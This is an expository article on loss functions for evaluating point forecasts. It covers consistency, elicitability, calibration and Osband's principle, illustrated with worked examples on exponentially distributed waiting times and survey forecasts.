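# Which loss functions give valid forecast comparisons: squared, absolute, Huber, log-cosh and asymmetric losses

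## Point forecasts, targets and average loss

A point forecast is a single number issued for a quantity that is not yet known, such as next quarter's economic growth, tomorrow's rainfall, or the number of beds a hospital will need in March. Forecast evaluation is the branch of statistics that deals with judging these forecasts once the outcomes are known and choosing between the people or models that supply them. Usually, the evaluator picks an error measure, averages it over many past cases, and prefers the forecaster with the lower average.

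Forecasters differ in which measure they use. Gneiting (2010), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, reviewed the 2008 volumes of a dozen journals and found that squared error dominated. In *Monthly Weather Review*, for example, 58 of the 63 papers that scored forecasts used squared error and 8 used absolute error. In Fildes and Goodwin's 2007 survey of businesses, which Gneiting also tabulates, 9% of respondents used squared error, 36% used absolute error and 44% used absolute percentage error, which expresses the miss as a share of the outcome. The choice matters because these measures often rank forecasts differently. A point forecast reduces an uncertain outcome to a single number, and which number scores best can depend on the measure.

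### Outcome, distribution, target

Y denotes the uncertain outcome and y the value that eventually occurs. A careful forecaster has a predictive distribution for Y, which is the set of probabilities she assigns to its possible values. Her point forecast x summarizes that distribution in one number. It can be the mean, which is the probability-weighted average of the possible values, or the median, which the outcome is as likely to exceed as to fall below. It can also be another quantile, such as the value that the outcome has a 90% chance of staying below, or the mode, which is the most likely value. The summary that a forecast is meant to report is called its target, or "functional" in statistics.

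If the distribution is symmetric with a single peak, the mean, median and mode are equal, so it doesn't matter which one the forecaster reports. They differ for skewed quantities such as incomes, rainfall or waiting times.

A loss function L(x, y) gives the penalty for forecasting x when y happens. Much of the literature, Gneiting included, calls it a "scoring function", but the object is the same. Over n past cases, the average loss of a forecaster is

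(1/n) × [L(x₁, y₁) + L(x₂, y₂) + … + L(xₙ, yₙ)],

and the lower average wins the comparison. The theoretical counterpart is the expected loss, E[L(x, Y)], which averages the penalty over everything that could happen, weighted by probability. With many comparable cases the average loss settles down near the expected loss. The number x that makes the expected loss as small as possible is the optimal forecast, or Bayes rule. It depends on the distribution and on the loss together. Under squared error it is the mean of the distribution, and under absolute error it is the median.

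### Five losses

Five losses are common in forecasting and in training statistical models. In each, x − y is the forecast error, which is positive when the forecast is too high.

- Squared error: L(x, y) = (x − y)².
- Absolute error: L(x, y) = |x − y|.
- Huber loss, with a threshold δ > 0: L(x, y) = ½(x − y)² when |x − y| ≤ δ, and δ|x − y| − ½δ² when |x − y| > δ.
- Log-cosh loss: L(x, y) = log cosh(x − y), with the natural logarithm and cosh(u) = (eᵘ + e⁻ᵘ)/2.
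- Asymmetric squared error, with a level τ between 0 and 1: L(x, y) = τ(x − y)² when y > x, and (1 − τ)(x − y)² when y ≤ x.

Huber loss is quadratic for errors up to δ in size and linear beyond that, with ½δ² subtracted from the linear part so that the two pieces meet. Log-cosh has a similar shape but uses a single formula for all errors. It is close to ½(x − y)² for small errors and close to |x − y| minus a constant for large ones. Asymmetric squared error is a parabola with one side steeper than the other, except at τ = ½, where it is half the ordinary squared error. The table gives some penalties for δ = 1 and τ = 0.8.

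| Loss | Forecast 0.5 too low | Forecast 2 too low | Forecast 2 too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 0.25 | 4 | 4 |
| Absolute error | 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| Huber (δ = 1) | 0.125 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Log-cosh | 0.120 | 1.325 | 1.325 |
| Asymmetric squared error (τ = 0.8) | 0.2 | 3.2 | 0.8 |

Only comparisons within a row are meaningful, because multiplying a loss by a positive constant doesn't change how it ranks forecasts. When an error grows fourfold, from 0.5 to 2, the penalty grows 16 times under squared error, 4 times under absolute error, 12 times under Huber loss and about 11 times under log-cosh. With τ = 0.8, the asymmetric losses penalize a forecast that is too low four times as much as one that is too high by the same amount. Huber, log-cosh and asymmetric squared error each have their own optimal forecast, which is generally neither the mean nor the median.

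### Two forecasters who know the same thing

Suppose Y follows the exponential distribution with mean 1, a standard model for waiting times. The probability that Y exceeds any y ≥ 0 is e⁻ʸ, so the median m solves e⁻ᵐ = ½, which gives m = log 2 ≈ 0.693. The mean is higher than the median because a few very long waits raise the average, and about 63% of outcomes fall below the mean.

Two forecasters both know this distribution exactly. One always forecasts its mean, 1, and the other always forecasts its median, 0.693.

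Take squared error first. Since E[Y] = 1 and E[Y²] = 2, the expected loss of a forecast x is

E[(x − Y)²] = x² − 2x + 2 = 1 + (x − 1)².

Forecasting 1 costs 1.000. Forecasting 0.693 costs 1 + (0.307)² = 1.094. The mean forecaster wins.

For absolute error, split the expected loss into the part that comes from forecasting too high and the part that comes from forecasting too low. Integrating (x − y)e⁻ʸ from 0 to x gives x − 1 + e⁻ˣ for the first part, and integrating (y − x)e⁻ʸ from x upwards gives e⁻ˣ for the second. Together,

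E[|x − Y|] = x − 1 + 2e⁻ˣ.

Forecasting 1 gives an average loss of 0.368 + 0.368 = 0.736, and forecasting 0.693 gives 0.193 + 0.500 = 0.693. The median forecaster now has the lower average loss, by about 6%.

A handful of cases shows where the reversal comes from. Suppose five waits turn out to be 0.1, 0.4, 0.7, 1.2 and 2.6.

| Outcome | Squared error of 1 | Squared error of 0.693 | Absolute error of 1 | Absolute error of 0.693 |
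|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.810 | 0.352 | 0.900 | 0.593 |
| 0.4 | 0.360 | 0.086 | 0.600 | 0.293 |
| 0.7 | 0.090 | 0.000 | 0.300 | 0.007 |
| 1.2 | 0.040 | 0.257 | 0.200 | 0.507 |
| 2.6 | 2.560 | 3.637 | 1.600 | 1.907 |
| Average | 0.772 | 0.866 | 0.720 | 0.661 |

The median forecaster is closer on three of the five waits, and over the whole distribution she is closer about 57% of the time. But the mean forecaster is closer on the long wait of 2.6, and squaring the errors makes that one case outweigh the other four. Absolute error counts each error only in proportion to its size.

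Neither forecaster is better until someone names a target or a loss, because they agree on every probability and differ only in which feature of the distribution they report. Choosing squared error implicitly favours the mean forecaster. Some forecasts are still much worse than both under either loss: always forecasting 5 gives an expected squared error of 17 and an expected absolute error of 4.01. Yet 5 would be the best forecast if each unit of under-forecasting were penalised about 150 times as heavily as each unit of over-forecasting.

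### Telling forecasters what to report

Allan Murphy and Harald Daan described this remedy for meteorologists in their chapter on forecast evaluation in Murphy and Katz's *Probability, Statistics, and Decision Making in the Atmospheric Sciences* (1985). They assume that forecasters work under a "directive", and they want the evaluator to choose a measure that fits it. In their example the directive is to "forecast the expected (or mean) value of the variable", and mean squared error fits because reporting the mean minimises its expected value.

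Gneiting gives the evaluator a choice between two kinds of guidance. The evaluator can disclose the loss in advance and leave each forecaster to work out the optimal forecast, or name the target and apply a loss that is consistent for it, roughly one whose expected value is smallest when the forecaster reports that target. Either would have settled the contest over the waiting times in advance. Guidance is still needed when a model replaces the human forecaster. *Deep Huber quantile regression networks* (2023) starts from the premise that a modeller needs a directive before making a point prediction.

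Economic surveys have mostly not specified which feature of a forecaster's probability distribution a point prediction should represent. Engelberg, Manski and Williams (2009), in *Comparing the Point Predictions and Subjective Probability Distributions of Professional Forecasters*, objected that users presume point predictions to be means, although the people who run the surveys ask only for a prediction, or a "best prediction", without defining "best". One respondent may then give a mean, another a median or a mode, and a third a quantile, because they consider errors in one direction worse than errors in the other. The paper used the Survey of Professional Forecasters, run by the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, which collects both point predictions and probabilities, so the two could be compared. Most of the point predictions were close to the centre of the forecaster's own distribution.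 The others tended to be more optimistic about the economy than the forecaster's own mean, median or mode.

The wording of a question is sometimes the only hint of which target a forecaster should report. Patton (2014), in *Comparing Possibly Misspecified Forecasts*, contrasts three American surveys. The Philadelphia panel's questionnaire includes "What do you expect to be the annual average CPI inflation rate", and the University of Michigan's consumer survey has a similar question about what people "expect" prices to do. To a statistician, "expect" suggests the mathematical expectation, or mean. The Livingston survey has only "What is your forecast", which leaves the target open.

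The hint is a weak one, though. The Philadelphia questionnaire is not uniform itself; the form that the Philadelphia Fed (2024) used for the second quarter of that year requests "your forecasts" of payroll employment. And outside statistics "expect" need not mean the mean at all. The New York Fed's *Survey of Market Expectations* (2026) has questions about respondents' "modal expectation" for the central bank's assets, a phrase that makes no sense if an expectation is always a mean. The same form also shows how little effort a proper directive takes. For the policy interest rate, the wording is "the most likely outcome (i.e., the mode)", and nobody has to guess. (The mode is an awkward choice for a different reason: for continuous outcomes in general, no loss has it as its optimal forecast.)

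The European Central Bank does not tell the forecasters on its panel whether to report a mean, a median or a mode. When it asked them which they report, 46% of those who answered said means, 23% modes and 20% medians (*Forecast processes and methodologies*, 2024). In 2008, 75% had said means. The panel is small, with 41 institutions. If everyone on such a panel held the exponential distribution above, those reporting means would say 1, those reporting medians 0.693 and those reporting modes 0, since the exponential density is highest at zero. The average of their forecasts, weighted by the 46%, 20% and 23% shares, would be about 0.67, which is not the mean, median or mode of the distribution.

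When forecasters were not told which target to report, researchers have tried to infer it from the forecasts and outcomes alone. If a forecast is the forecaster's mean, her errors should not be predictable from anything she knew at the time, and similar conditions hold for other targets. Dimitriadis, Patton and Schmidt (2019), in *Testing Forecast Rationality for Measures of Central Tendency*, applied such tests to nearly 4,000 answers to a New York Fed question about what people believe they will earn in four months. The tests rejected means and medians, but not modes. This does not prove that the answers were modes, and for younger respondents with below-median incomes the tests rejected all three. The growth forecasts of the Federal Reserve's staff, by contrast, looked like means.

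*Interpretation of point forecasts with unknown directive* (Schmidt, Katzfuss and Gneiting, 2015) also examined the staff's growth forecasts but interpreted them differently. It allowed the target to vary with circumstances and found that the forecasts tended to exaggerate when extreme outcomes seemed likely. Two careful analyses thus disagree about the target of the same forecasts, which is a fair argument for stating the directive at the start. Some ambiguity would remain even with unlimited data. If the distributions are symmetric, the mean and median forecasts are identical, so they can't be distinguished. The exact loss function a forecaster had in mind can't be identified from the forecasts either, because many loss functions have the same optimal forecast.

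Patton argues that naming a target is generally not enough. Forecasters work with imperfect models and different information, and two losses that are both consistent for the mean can then rank the forecasters differently. He recommends that survey designers announce the one loss they intend to use.

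## The derivative of a loss and why its mean should be zero at the target

For squared and absolute error, the optimal forecast in the waiting-time example came from a separate formula for the expected loss. There is a shortcut that works for most losses and also reveals whether a given forecast is too high or too low. It uses the derivative of the loss with respect to the forecast, ∂L(x, y)/∂x, which is the rate at which the penalty changes as the forecast x rises while the outcome y stays fixed. This derivative is the score of the loss. (Many forecasting papers use "score" for the loss itself.)

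### From the smallest expected loss to a zero average

Raise a forecast slightly, from x to x + h. For each possible outcome, the penalty changes by about h times the score. Averaging over all the outcomes, the expected loss changes by about h times the average score. In symbols,

d/dx E[L(x, Y)] = E[∂L(x, Y)/∂x].

If the average score is positive, a slightly lower forecast has a smaller expected loss. If it is negative, a slightly higher forecast does. At the optimal forecast neither change can help, so the average score there must be zero:

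E[∂L(x, Y)/∂x] = 0 when x is the optimal forecast.

This is the zero-mean condition, and the formulas for the waiting times agree with it. The expected squared error was 1 + (x − 1)², whose derivative is 2(x − 1). Averaging the score 2(x − Y) directly gives the same result, which is zero at the mean, x = 1. For absolute error, the score is +1 when the forecast is too high and −1 when it is too low, so its average is P(Y < x) − P(Y > x) = 1 − 2e⁻ˣ, which is zero at the median, x = log 2.

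The condition also gives a quick check of whether a loss fits a target. We set x to the target and see whether the scores average zero for every distribution. Constant factors don't matter, since 2(x − Y) and x − Y average zero at the same forecast. A function whose average is zero exactly at the target is an identification function. Osband's principle, covered in the next section, links each such function to the losses that suit the target.

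### Five scores at the mean of the waiting times

The table gives the score of each loss and the average score at x = 1, the mean of the exponential distribution. The last column uses a normally distributed outcome with mean 1 and standard deviation 1 instead of the waiting times.

| Loss | Score | Average at the mean, exponential | Optimal forecast for the exponential | Average at the mean, normal |
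|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 2(x − y) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Absolute error | +1 if x > y, −1 if x < y | 0.264 | below 1 | 0 |
| Huber (δ = 1) | x − y, capped at −1 and 1 | 0.135 | below 1 | 0 |
| Log-cosh | tanh(x − y) | 0.104 | below 1 | 0 |
| Asymmetric squared error (τ = 0.7) | 1.4(x − y) if y > x, 0.6(x − y) if y ≤ x | −0.294 | above 1 | −0.319 |

The absolute-error figure is the share of waits below the mean minus the share above it, 0.632 − 0.368.

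For Huber loss, the derivative is the error 1 − Y, capped at −1 for waits longer than 2. The uncapped error averages zero. The cap raises the average by E[max(Y − 2, 0)] = e⁻² ≈ 0.135, so the derivative averages 0.135 instead of zero.

The score of log-cosh is the hyperbolic tangent of the error. It is smooth, stays close to the error when the error is small, and levels off at −1 and 1 when the error is large. Substituting u = e⁻ʸ in the integral gives an exact average score of 1 − (2/e) arctan(e) ≈ 0.104.

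At the mean, the average amount by which the forecast is too high equals the average amount by which it is too low. For the waiting times, both are e⁻¹ = 0.368. Asymmetric squared error weights the first by 0.6 and the second by 1.4, so its mean derivative is 0.6 × 0.368 − 1.4 × 0.368 = −0.294.

If the average is positive, the expected loss is rising at x = 1, so the optimal forecast is lower. If the average is negative, the optimal forecast is higher. Tyralis and Papacharalampous (2026), in *Variable transformations in consistent loss functions*, use this sign convention to define an "oriented" identification function, whose average is positive exactly when the forecast exceeds the target. The size of the average is harder to interpret because it is the slope of the expected loss, not the distance to the optimal forecast. For example, the median is 0.307 below the mean, but the average absolute-error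 score at the mean is 0.264.

The zeros in the last column come from symmetry. If Y is symmetric about its mean, a forecast of the mean is as likely to be too high by a given amount as too low by the same amount. Under squared error, absolute error, Huber loss and log-cosh, the scores for these two outcomes have the same size and opposite signs, so they cancel. Asymmetric squared error weights the two directions differently, so its scores don't cancel. Its average score at the mean is (1 − 2τ) E|Y − E[Y]| for any distribution, skewed or not. The −0.294 therefore comes entirely from the weights, while the nonzero values for absolute error, Huber loss and log-cosh come entirely from the skewness of the waiting times.

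### Where a zero average is not a minimum, and where there is no zero

The expected loss has zero slope at a smooth minimum, but it can also have zero slope at a maximum. If the loss is convex, its derivative never falls as the forecast rises, so the average derivative never falls either, and any forecast where that average is zero minimises the expected loss. All five losses in the table are convex.

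Some losses level off for large errors and are not convex, so their mean derivative can be zero at a forecast that does not minimize the expected loss. One example is L(x, y) = e²/(1 + e²) with e = x − y, which approaches 1 as the error grows. When the outcome is −2 or 2 with equal probability, the derivative with respect to x at x = 0 is 0.16 or −0.16, so its mean is zero. But the expected loss has a local maximum there, at 0.80, compared with 0.47 at x = 2. The best forecasts are close to 2 and −2.

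Granger (1999), in *Outline of forecast theory using generalized cost functions*, states that when the loss and the distribution are both symmetric, the mean is optimal if the distribution has a single peak or if the loss increases strictly as the error moves away from zero. The first condition is sufficient, but the second, as he words it, is too weak. In this example, the loss e²/(1 + e²) increases strictly away from zero, yet the mean is the worst forecast between the two peaks. Requiring the loss to be convex would fix the second condition.

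Absolute error has no derivative where the forecast equals the outcome, because its graph has a kink there. For a continuous outcome such as a waiting time, the probability that the forecast is exactly right is zero, so the kink doesn't affect the average derivative. Granger calls non-differentiability at a known point "just a technicality", since a smooth loss can approximate the original as closely as we like.

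The kink in absolute loss matters when outcomes repeat, as with counts or with rainfall that is often exactly zero. Suppose Y is 0 with probability 0.40, 1 with probability 0.35 and 5 with probability 0.25, so the median is 1. The average score is 0.40 − 0.60 = −0.20 for a forecast slightly below 1 and 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.50 for a forecast slightly above 1. It is not zero at any forecast. The slope of the expected loss is still zero or negative just to the left of the optimal forecast and zero or positive just to the right. Equivalently, the average score is zero at the optimal forecast for some choice of score at the kink between −1 and 1 (a "subgradient"). Here that score is −3/7, because 0.40 − 0.35 × 3/7 − 0.25 = 0. Huber loss, log-cosh and asymmetric squared error have no kink, so they avoid this problem.

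### Errors, scores and loss differences

A forecast is unbiased when its errors average zero, E[x − Y] = 0. Under squared error this is the same as the zero-mean condition, because the score is twice the error. Under other losses the two conditions differ. In the waiting-time example, the forecast of 1 has an average error of 0 and an average absolute-error score of 0.264, while the median forecast of 0.693 has an average error of −0.307 and an average absolute-error score of 0. A forecaster who correctly reports medians of a skewed quantity will therefore look biased to anyone who checks only her average error.

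Two forecasts tie when the difference between their losses averages zero. This average uses the losses themselves, not their derivatives. Forecasts of 0.5 and 1.5 for the waiting time both have an expected squared error of 1.25, so they tie. Neither is optimal, because their average scores are −1 and +1 rather than zero. Tests on loss differences, covered later, assess whether one forecast beats another, not whether either is good.

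### What the forecaster knew

In practice, forecasts change as the forecaster gets new information, so the derivative of the loss must have mean zero given whatever she knows when she makes each forecast. If its mean were not zero in months that follow a high figure, for example, she could lower her expected loss by adjusting her forecasts for those months.

Granger writes Z for the derivative of the loss at the error of the optimal forecast and shows that E[Z | information] = 0, where the information is everything the forecaster used. It follows that Z is uncorrelated with anything the forecaster could have computed at the time, including past outcomes, past errors and the forecast itself. Patton and Timmermann (2010), in *Generalized Forecast Errors, a Change of Measure, and Forecast Optimality*, call Z the "generalized forecast error" because it plays the role that the ordinary error plays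 under squared error.

To test this result, an evaluator computes the score for each past case, regresses it on a constant and on variables that the forecaster knew, and checks whether all the coefficients are near zero. For forecasts one step ahead, the scores should also be uncorrelated over time. For forecasts h steps ahead, scores fewer than h periods apart may be correlated, because the forecaster issued the later forecast before seeing the earlier outcome.

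Under squared error, the test reduces to a regression of outcomes on forecasts, in which the intercept should be 0 and the slope 1. Economists often use this regression to judge whether expectations are rational, but Granger warns that the result need not hold under other losses. One of his own results provides an example. Suppose the outcome's distribution has a fixed shape but a mean and standard deviation that vary over time, and the forecaster's loss is asymmetric squared error. Her optimal forecast is then the mean plus a constant k times the standard deviation. Her errors average k times the standard deviation, so they are larger in volatile periods and can be predicted by anyone who knows the volatility. A test for predictable errors would therefore reject her forecasts even though they are optimal, whereas a test of the scores would not, because the scores are unpredictable.

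Patton and Timmermann also show that a change of probabilities can restore the properties that optimal forecasts have under squared error. In the formulas above, each score is the error multiplied by a positive weight. For Huber loss with δ = 1, the weight is 1 for small errors and 1/|x − y| for large ones. So if the scores average zero, the errors also average zero once each outcome's probability is multiplied by its weight and the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one.

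No one can check the scores against every function of everything the forecaster knew. A regression covers only the variables someone thought to include, so a forecast that passes the test may still leave out important information.

### Calibration and ranking

Forecasts that satisfy the zero-mean condition for their target are calibrated, which means that they agree with the outcomes on average. The strength of this property depends on which cases the average includes. *Model Comparison and Calibration Assessment* (Fissler, Lorentzen and Mayer, 2022), a guide for actuaries, distinguishes three versions. Unconditional calibration averages over all cases. Auto-calibration requires the target to equal the forecast among cases that received the same forecast. Conditional calibration requires the same among cases with the same known characteristics.

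The waiting times show how weak the unconditional version is. Suppose that a forecaster learns in advance only whether a wait will be short (below the median of 0.693) or long (above it). Under squared error, she forecasts the average wait in each case, which is 0.307 for short waits and 1.693 for long ones. A second forecaster always forecasts 1. A third gets the same information as the first but misreads it and swaps the two forecasts.

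| Forecaster | Short wait | Long wait | Average score, all waits | Average score, short waits | Average score, long waits | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informed | 0.307 | 1.693 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.520 |
| Constant | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.386 | −1.386 | 1.000 |
| Swapped | 1.693 | 0.307 | 0 | 2.773 | −2.773 | 2.441 |

All three forecasts have an average score of zero, although the worst has nearly five times the expected squared error of the best. Checking auto-calibration shows that the swapped forecasts are wrong, because the waits for which she says 1.693 last 0.307 on average. It doesn't show this for the constant forecast, which equals the mean wait over all the cases that receive it. Only someone who has the tip can see that the constant is too high for short waits and too low for long ones.

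A calibrated forecast can also have a higher expected loss than a miscalibrated one. If the informed forecaster added 0.5 to both of her forecasts, her errors would average 0.5 and she would fail the unconditional check. Her expected squared error would be 0.520 + 0.250 = 0.770, which is still lower than that of the constant forecast.

Fissler and colleagues found the same pattern in data on workers' compensation claims. They fitted several models of the cost of a claim to three quarters of about 82,000 claims and evaluated them on the rest. One model always predicted the average cost in the training data, about 13,000. Its average error on the test claims was −24, the closest to zero of any model, and a test of whether the true average error was zero gave a p-value of 0.95. The best model, boosted decision trees with a bias correction, had an average error of 96. But under the Gamma deviance,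 a loss that suits the mean of a positive quantity, the constant scored 5.04 and the trees 3.50. Another model also beat the constant, with 3.68, even though its average error was −1,207 and the test clearly rejected a true average error of zero.

They explain these figures by splitting the average loss into three parts:

average loss = uncertainty + miscalibration − resolution.

Uncertainty is the loss of the best constant forecast, and resolution is how much the information in the forecasts can reduce that loss. The constant had zero miscalibration and zero resolution, so its loss equaled the uncertainty. The trees had a miscalibration of 0.088 and a resolution of 1.63. In the table above, the swapped forecaster has an uncertainty of 1, the same resolution as the informed one (0.480), and a miscalibration of 1.922. The zero-mean condition concerns only miscalibration, but a comparison of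 average losses depends on all three terms.

Banks forecast their Value at Risk, a level that the day's trading loss should exceed only rarely, such as on 1% of days. Supervisors traditionally check these forecasts by counting the days on which the trading loss exceeded the forecast, which amounts to averaging the derivative of the quantile loss. Nolde and Ziegel (2016), in *Elicitability and backtesting*, prefer a conditional version of this check because risk changes from day to day, but argue that neither version is "suited to compare" two methods.

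*Expected Shortfall is jointly elicitable with Value at Risk* (Fissler, Ziegel and Gneiting, 2015) demonstrates the difficulty with 10,000 simulated samples of 250 days each. Each day's return was normal with variance 1 and a mean that varied randomly. One forecaster knew each day's mean, while the other knew only the long-run distribution of returns, with mean 0 and variance 2. Traditional tests tended to accept the second forecaster's model even though a better-informed one was available. More data would not help the tests reject it, because it is exactly right for someone who doesn't know the daily mean.

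### Driving the average score to zero

Angelopoulos, Jordan and Tibshirani (2025), in *Gradient Equilibrium in Online Learning*, turn the zero-mean condition from a check on finished forecasts into a goal for forecasts that a program issues one at a time and adjusts after each outcome. A sequence of forecasts is in "gradient equilibrium" if the average of its scores tends to zero as the sequence grows. Under squared error, the average forecast then approaches the average outcome, and under the quantile loss, the share of outcomes at or below the forecast approaches the chosen level. They make no assumption about how the outcomes arise, so the result covers data whose behaviour changes over time.

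The simplest method is to subtract a fixed multiple η of the latest score from the forecast. Under absolute error, that moves the forecast by η towards the latest outcome. With the five waits from the first section (0.1, 0.4, 0.7, 1.2 and 2.6), a first forecast of 1 and η = 0.1, the forecasts are 1, 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.8, and the next would be 0.9. The scores are 1, 1, 1, −1 and −1, which average 0.2.

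The same average follows from the first and last forecasts alone. Every change in the forecast is −η times a score, so after T outcomes

average score = (first forecast − next forecast) / (ηT),

which here is (1 − 0.9)/(0.1 × 5) = 0.2. As long as the forecasts stay within some range, the numerator is bounded while the denominator keeps growing. If the forecast has moved by at most 2 after 1,000 outcomes, the average score is at most 0.02 in size.

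This guarantee also concerns calibration, not accuracy. Angelopoulos and colleagues compare it with "no regret", the usual goal in online learning, which requires the average loss to approach that of the best constant forecast chosen in hindsight. Neither property implies the other. Suppose the outcome is always 0 and the loss is absolute error. Forecasts of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on have an average loss that tends to zero, but they are all too high, so the average score stays at 1. If the forecasts instead alternate between 1 and −1, the scores cancel but the average loss stays at 1.

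The step size involves the same trade-off. When Angelopoulos and colleagues applied the method with η = 0.2 to half the squared error and independent standard normal outcomes, the average error went to zero, but the average loss stayed above the unavoidable 0.5 of the best constant forecast. The gap works out at about 0.056 per forecast, because the forecast keeps moving toward the latest outcome. Shrinking the steps over time is the usual way to remove this gap.

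The method is most useful for correcting forecasts that are already informative. Angelopoulos and colleagues applied it to a model that predicts how long patients stay in a Boston hospital, with a separate adjustment for each ethnic group and each marital status. In the long run, the average error goes to zero within every group, which is stronger than a zero average over all patients. This result covers only the groups included in the adjustment.

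## Which targets can be compared at all: consistency and elicitability

A zero average score is evidence that one forecaster reports her target correctly on average. To rank two forecasters, the evaluator needs a loss whose expected value is lowest only when the forecast equals the target they both report. Many targets have a family of such losses, but some, including the variance, have none.

### Consistent losses and the class of distributions

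Let T(F) be the value of a target under the distribution F. Any claim about the target concerns a class of distributions, for example all those with a finite mean, and the evaluator has to believe that the true distribution belongs to it. A loss L is consistent for the target relative to the class if

E[L(T(F), Y)] ≤ E[L(x, Y)]

for every forecast x and every F in the class, where Y follows F. It is strictly consistent if only the target attains the minimum. Without strictness the definition is too generous, because a loss that gives every forecast the same penalty is consistent for every target. A target is elicitable relative to the class if at least one strictly consistent loss exists.

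Whether a loss is strictly consistent can depend on the class of distributions considered. For example, a waiting time with density 2/y³ for y ≥ 1 has mean 2 but infinite variance. Every forecast then has an infinite expected squared error, so the mean does no better than any other number. Squared error is therefore strictly consistent for the mean only relative to distributions with a finite variance. Subtracting y², which doesn't depend on the forecast x, gives the loss x² − 2xy. Its expected value here is x² − 4x, which is finite and smallest at the mean, x = 2.

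A target is more easily elicitable on a narrow class of distributions. An exponential distribution with mean μ has variance μ², so among exponential distributions the loss (√x − y)² is strictly consistent for the variance, because its expected value, (√x − μ)² + μ², is smallest only at x = μ². This loss is little help to an evaluator who isn't sure that the outcome is exponential. In general, a proof that a target is elicitable is more useful when it covers a large class, while a proof that it is not elicitable is more useful when it applies even to a small class.

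Finding a consistent loss means fixing the target, while finding an optimal forecast means fixing the loss. Gneiting shows that these problems are equivalent, in that a loss is consistent for a target relative to a class exactly when the target is an optimal forecast under that loss for every distribution in the class. This follows immediately because both statements are the inequality above.

The duality lets an evaluator work out which target an unfamiliar loss implies. For positive outcomes, the forecast x that minimizes expected squared relative error, (x − y)²/x², is E[Y²]/E[Y], so this loss is consistent for that ratio rather than the mean. For the exponential waiting times with mean 1, the expected loss is 1 − 2/x + 2/x², which is smallest at x = 2, twice the mean. The loss y(x − y)² has the same target.

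### Osband's principle

The derivative of y(x − y)² with respect to the forecast x is 2(xy − y²), and the derivative of (x − y)²/x² is (2/x³)(xy − y²). Both contain the factor xy − y², which is an identification function for E[Y²]/E[Y] because its expected value, x E[Y] − E[Y²], is zero exactly when x equals that ratio. The remaining factors, 2 and 2/x³, do not depend on the outcome y.

Kent Osband showed in his 1985 doctoral thesis that this pattern is general. Under suitable conditions, every smooth consistent loss satisfies

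∂L(x, y)/∂x = h(x) V(x, y),

where V is an identification function for the target and h is a function of the forecast only.

The argument is short for an outcome that takes the value a with probability p and b with probability 1 − p. Let x be the target of this distribution and L′ the score. By the definition of V, p V(x, a) + (1 − p) V(x, b) = 0. By the zero-mean condition, p L′(x, a) + (1 − p) L′(x, b) = 0. Together these give

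L′(x, a)/V(x, a) = L′(x, b)/V(x, b).

The values a and b lie on opposite sides of x. Holding a fixed and varying b, then doing the reverse, shows that the ratio is the same for every outcome. It can therefore depend only on x, and we call it h(x).

The principle also works in reverse, to construct losses. Suppose the sign of V is chosen so that its average is positive when the forecast is too high. Integrating h(x)V(x, y) over x, for any positive h, then gives a loss whose expected value falls until the forecast reaches the target and rises after it. Each row of the table comes from such an integration, with a term in y added so that a perfect forecast has zero loss. The second, fourth and sixth rows are for positive outcomes.

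| Target | Identification function | h(x) | Resulting loss | Optimal forecast, waiting times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | x − y | 2 | (x − y)² | 1 |
| Mean | x − y | 1/x² | y/x − log(y/x) − 1 | 1 |
| Median | 1 if y ≤ x, else 0, minus ½ | 2 | \|x − y\| | 0.693 |
| Median | same | 2/x | \|log x − log y\| | 0.693 |
| E[Y²]/E[Y] | xy − y² | 2 | y(x − y)² | 2 |
| E[Y²]/E[Y] | xy − y² | 2/x³ | (x − y)²/x² | 2 |

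Letting h range over all positive functions gives the Bregman losses for the mean and the generalised piecewise linear losses for the median and other quantiles, which the next two sections cover.

The two-outcome argument needs a class that contains two-point distributions, but an evaluator of rainfall or share prices may want to consider only continuous ones. Fissler and Ziegel (2015), in *Higher order elicitability and Osband's principle*, proved a version that doesn't need two-point distributions. It requires the class to contain all mixtures of its members, the target to vary enough within the class, and the expected loss to have a continuous derivative. It also covers targets made up of several numbers, in which case h is a matrix.

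### Transforming the forecast or the outcome

Modellers often make new losses by transforming the variables in old ones, which usually changes the target. Osband also showed that if L is consistent for a target T and g is a one-to-one function, then L(g⁻¹(x), y) is consistent for g(T). For example, (log x − y)² is consistent for the exponential of the mean, which is e ≈ 2.718 for the waiting times.

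Researchers who work with skewed quantities or extremes often transform both the forecast and the outcome, for instance by computing squared error on logarithms. Tyralis and Papacharalampous showed that if L is consistent for T, then L(g(x), g(y)) is consistent for the number obtained by transforming the outcome with g, taking T of the result, and transforming back. For squared error on logarithms this is exp(E[log Y]), the geometric mean, which is 0.561 for the waiting times. For squared error on square roots it is (E[√Y])² = π/4 ≈ 0.785. A modeller who fits waiting times on the log scale and reads the forecasts as means will therefore understate the mean wait by 44%, even with unlimited data. Absolute error on logarithms still gives the median, because an increasing transformation moves the median along with the outcomes.

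### A condition that every elicitable target satisfies

Suppose that two distributions, F₀ and F₁, have the same target value t and that L is a strictly consistent loss. Draw the outcome from F₁ with probability λ and from F₀ otherwise. The outcome then follows a mixture of the two, and the expected loss of a forecast x is

(1 − λ) E₀[L(x, Y)] + λ E₁[L(x, Y)],

where E₀ and E₁ are averages under F₀ and F₁. Each term is smallest at t and nowhere else, so the sum is too. If the mixture belongs to the class, its target value must therefore also be t. Put another way, an elicitable target has convex level sets: the distributions that share a target value include every mixture of themselves that the class contains.

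The variance violates this condition. An outcome that is certain to be 0 has variance 0, and so does an outcome that is certain to be 1. Their equal mixture, which is 0 or 1 with probability one half each, has variance 0.25. A strictly consistent loss for the variance would make 0 the best forecast for both certain outcomes and hence for the mixture, where it is wrong, so no such loss exists.

The counterexample doesn't require outcomes known with certainty. Two normal distributions with variance 1 and means 0 and 2 have an equal mixture with variance 2, which is higher because the means differ. If all the distributions share a known mean μ, the variance is the average of (Y − μ)², so squared error between the variance forecast and (Y − μ)² elicits it.

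Convex level sets are necessary for elicitability, but Gneiting left open in 2010 whether they are also sufficient. Lambert, Pennock and Shoham, who introduced the word "elicitable" in 2008, had worked with a finite set of possible outcomes. In *Elicitation and Identification of Properties* (2014), Steinwart, Pasin and colleagues answered the question for single-number targets in a general setting. They showed that under regularity conditions, the most important being that the target changes continuously with the distribution, a target has convex level sets exactly when it is elicitable, and exactly when it has an identification function. An evaluator who can test the calibration of forecasts for such a target can therefore also rank them.

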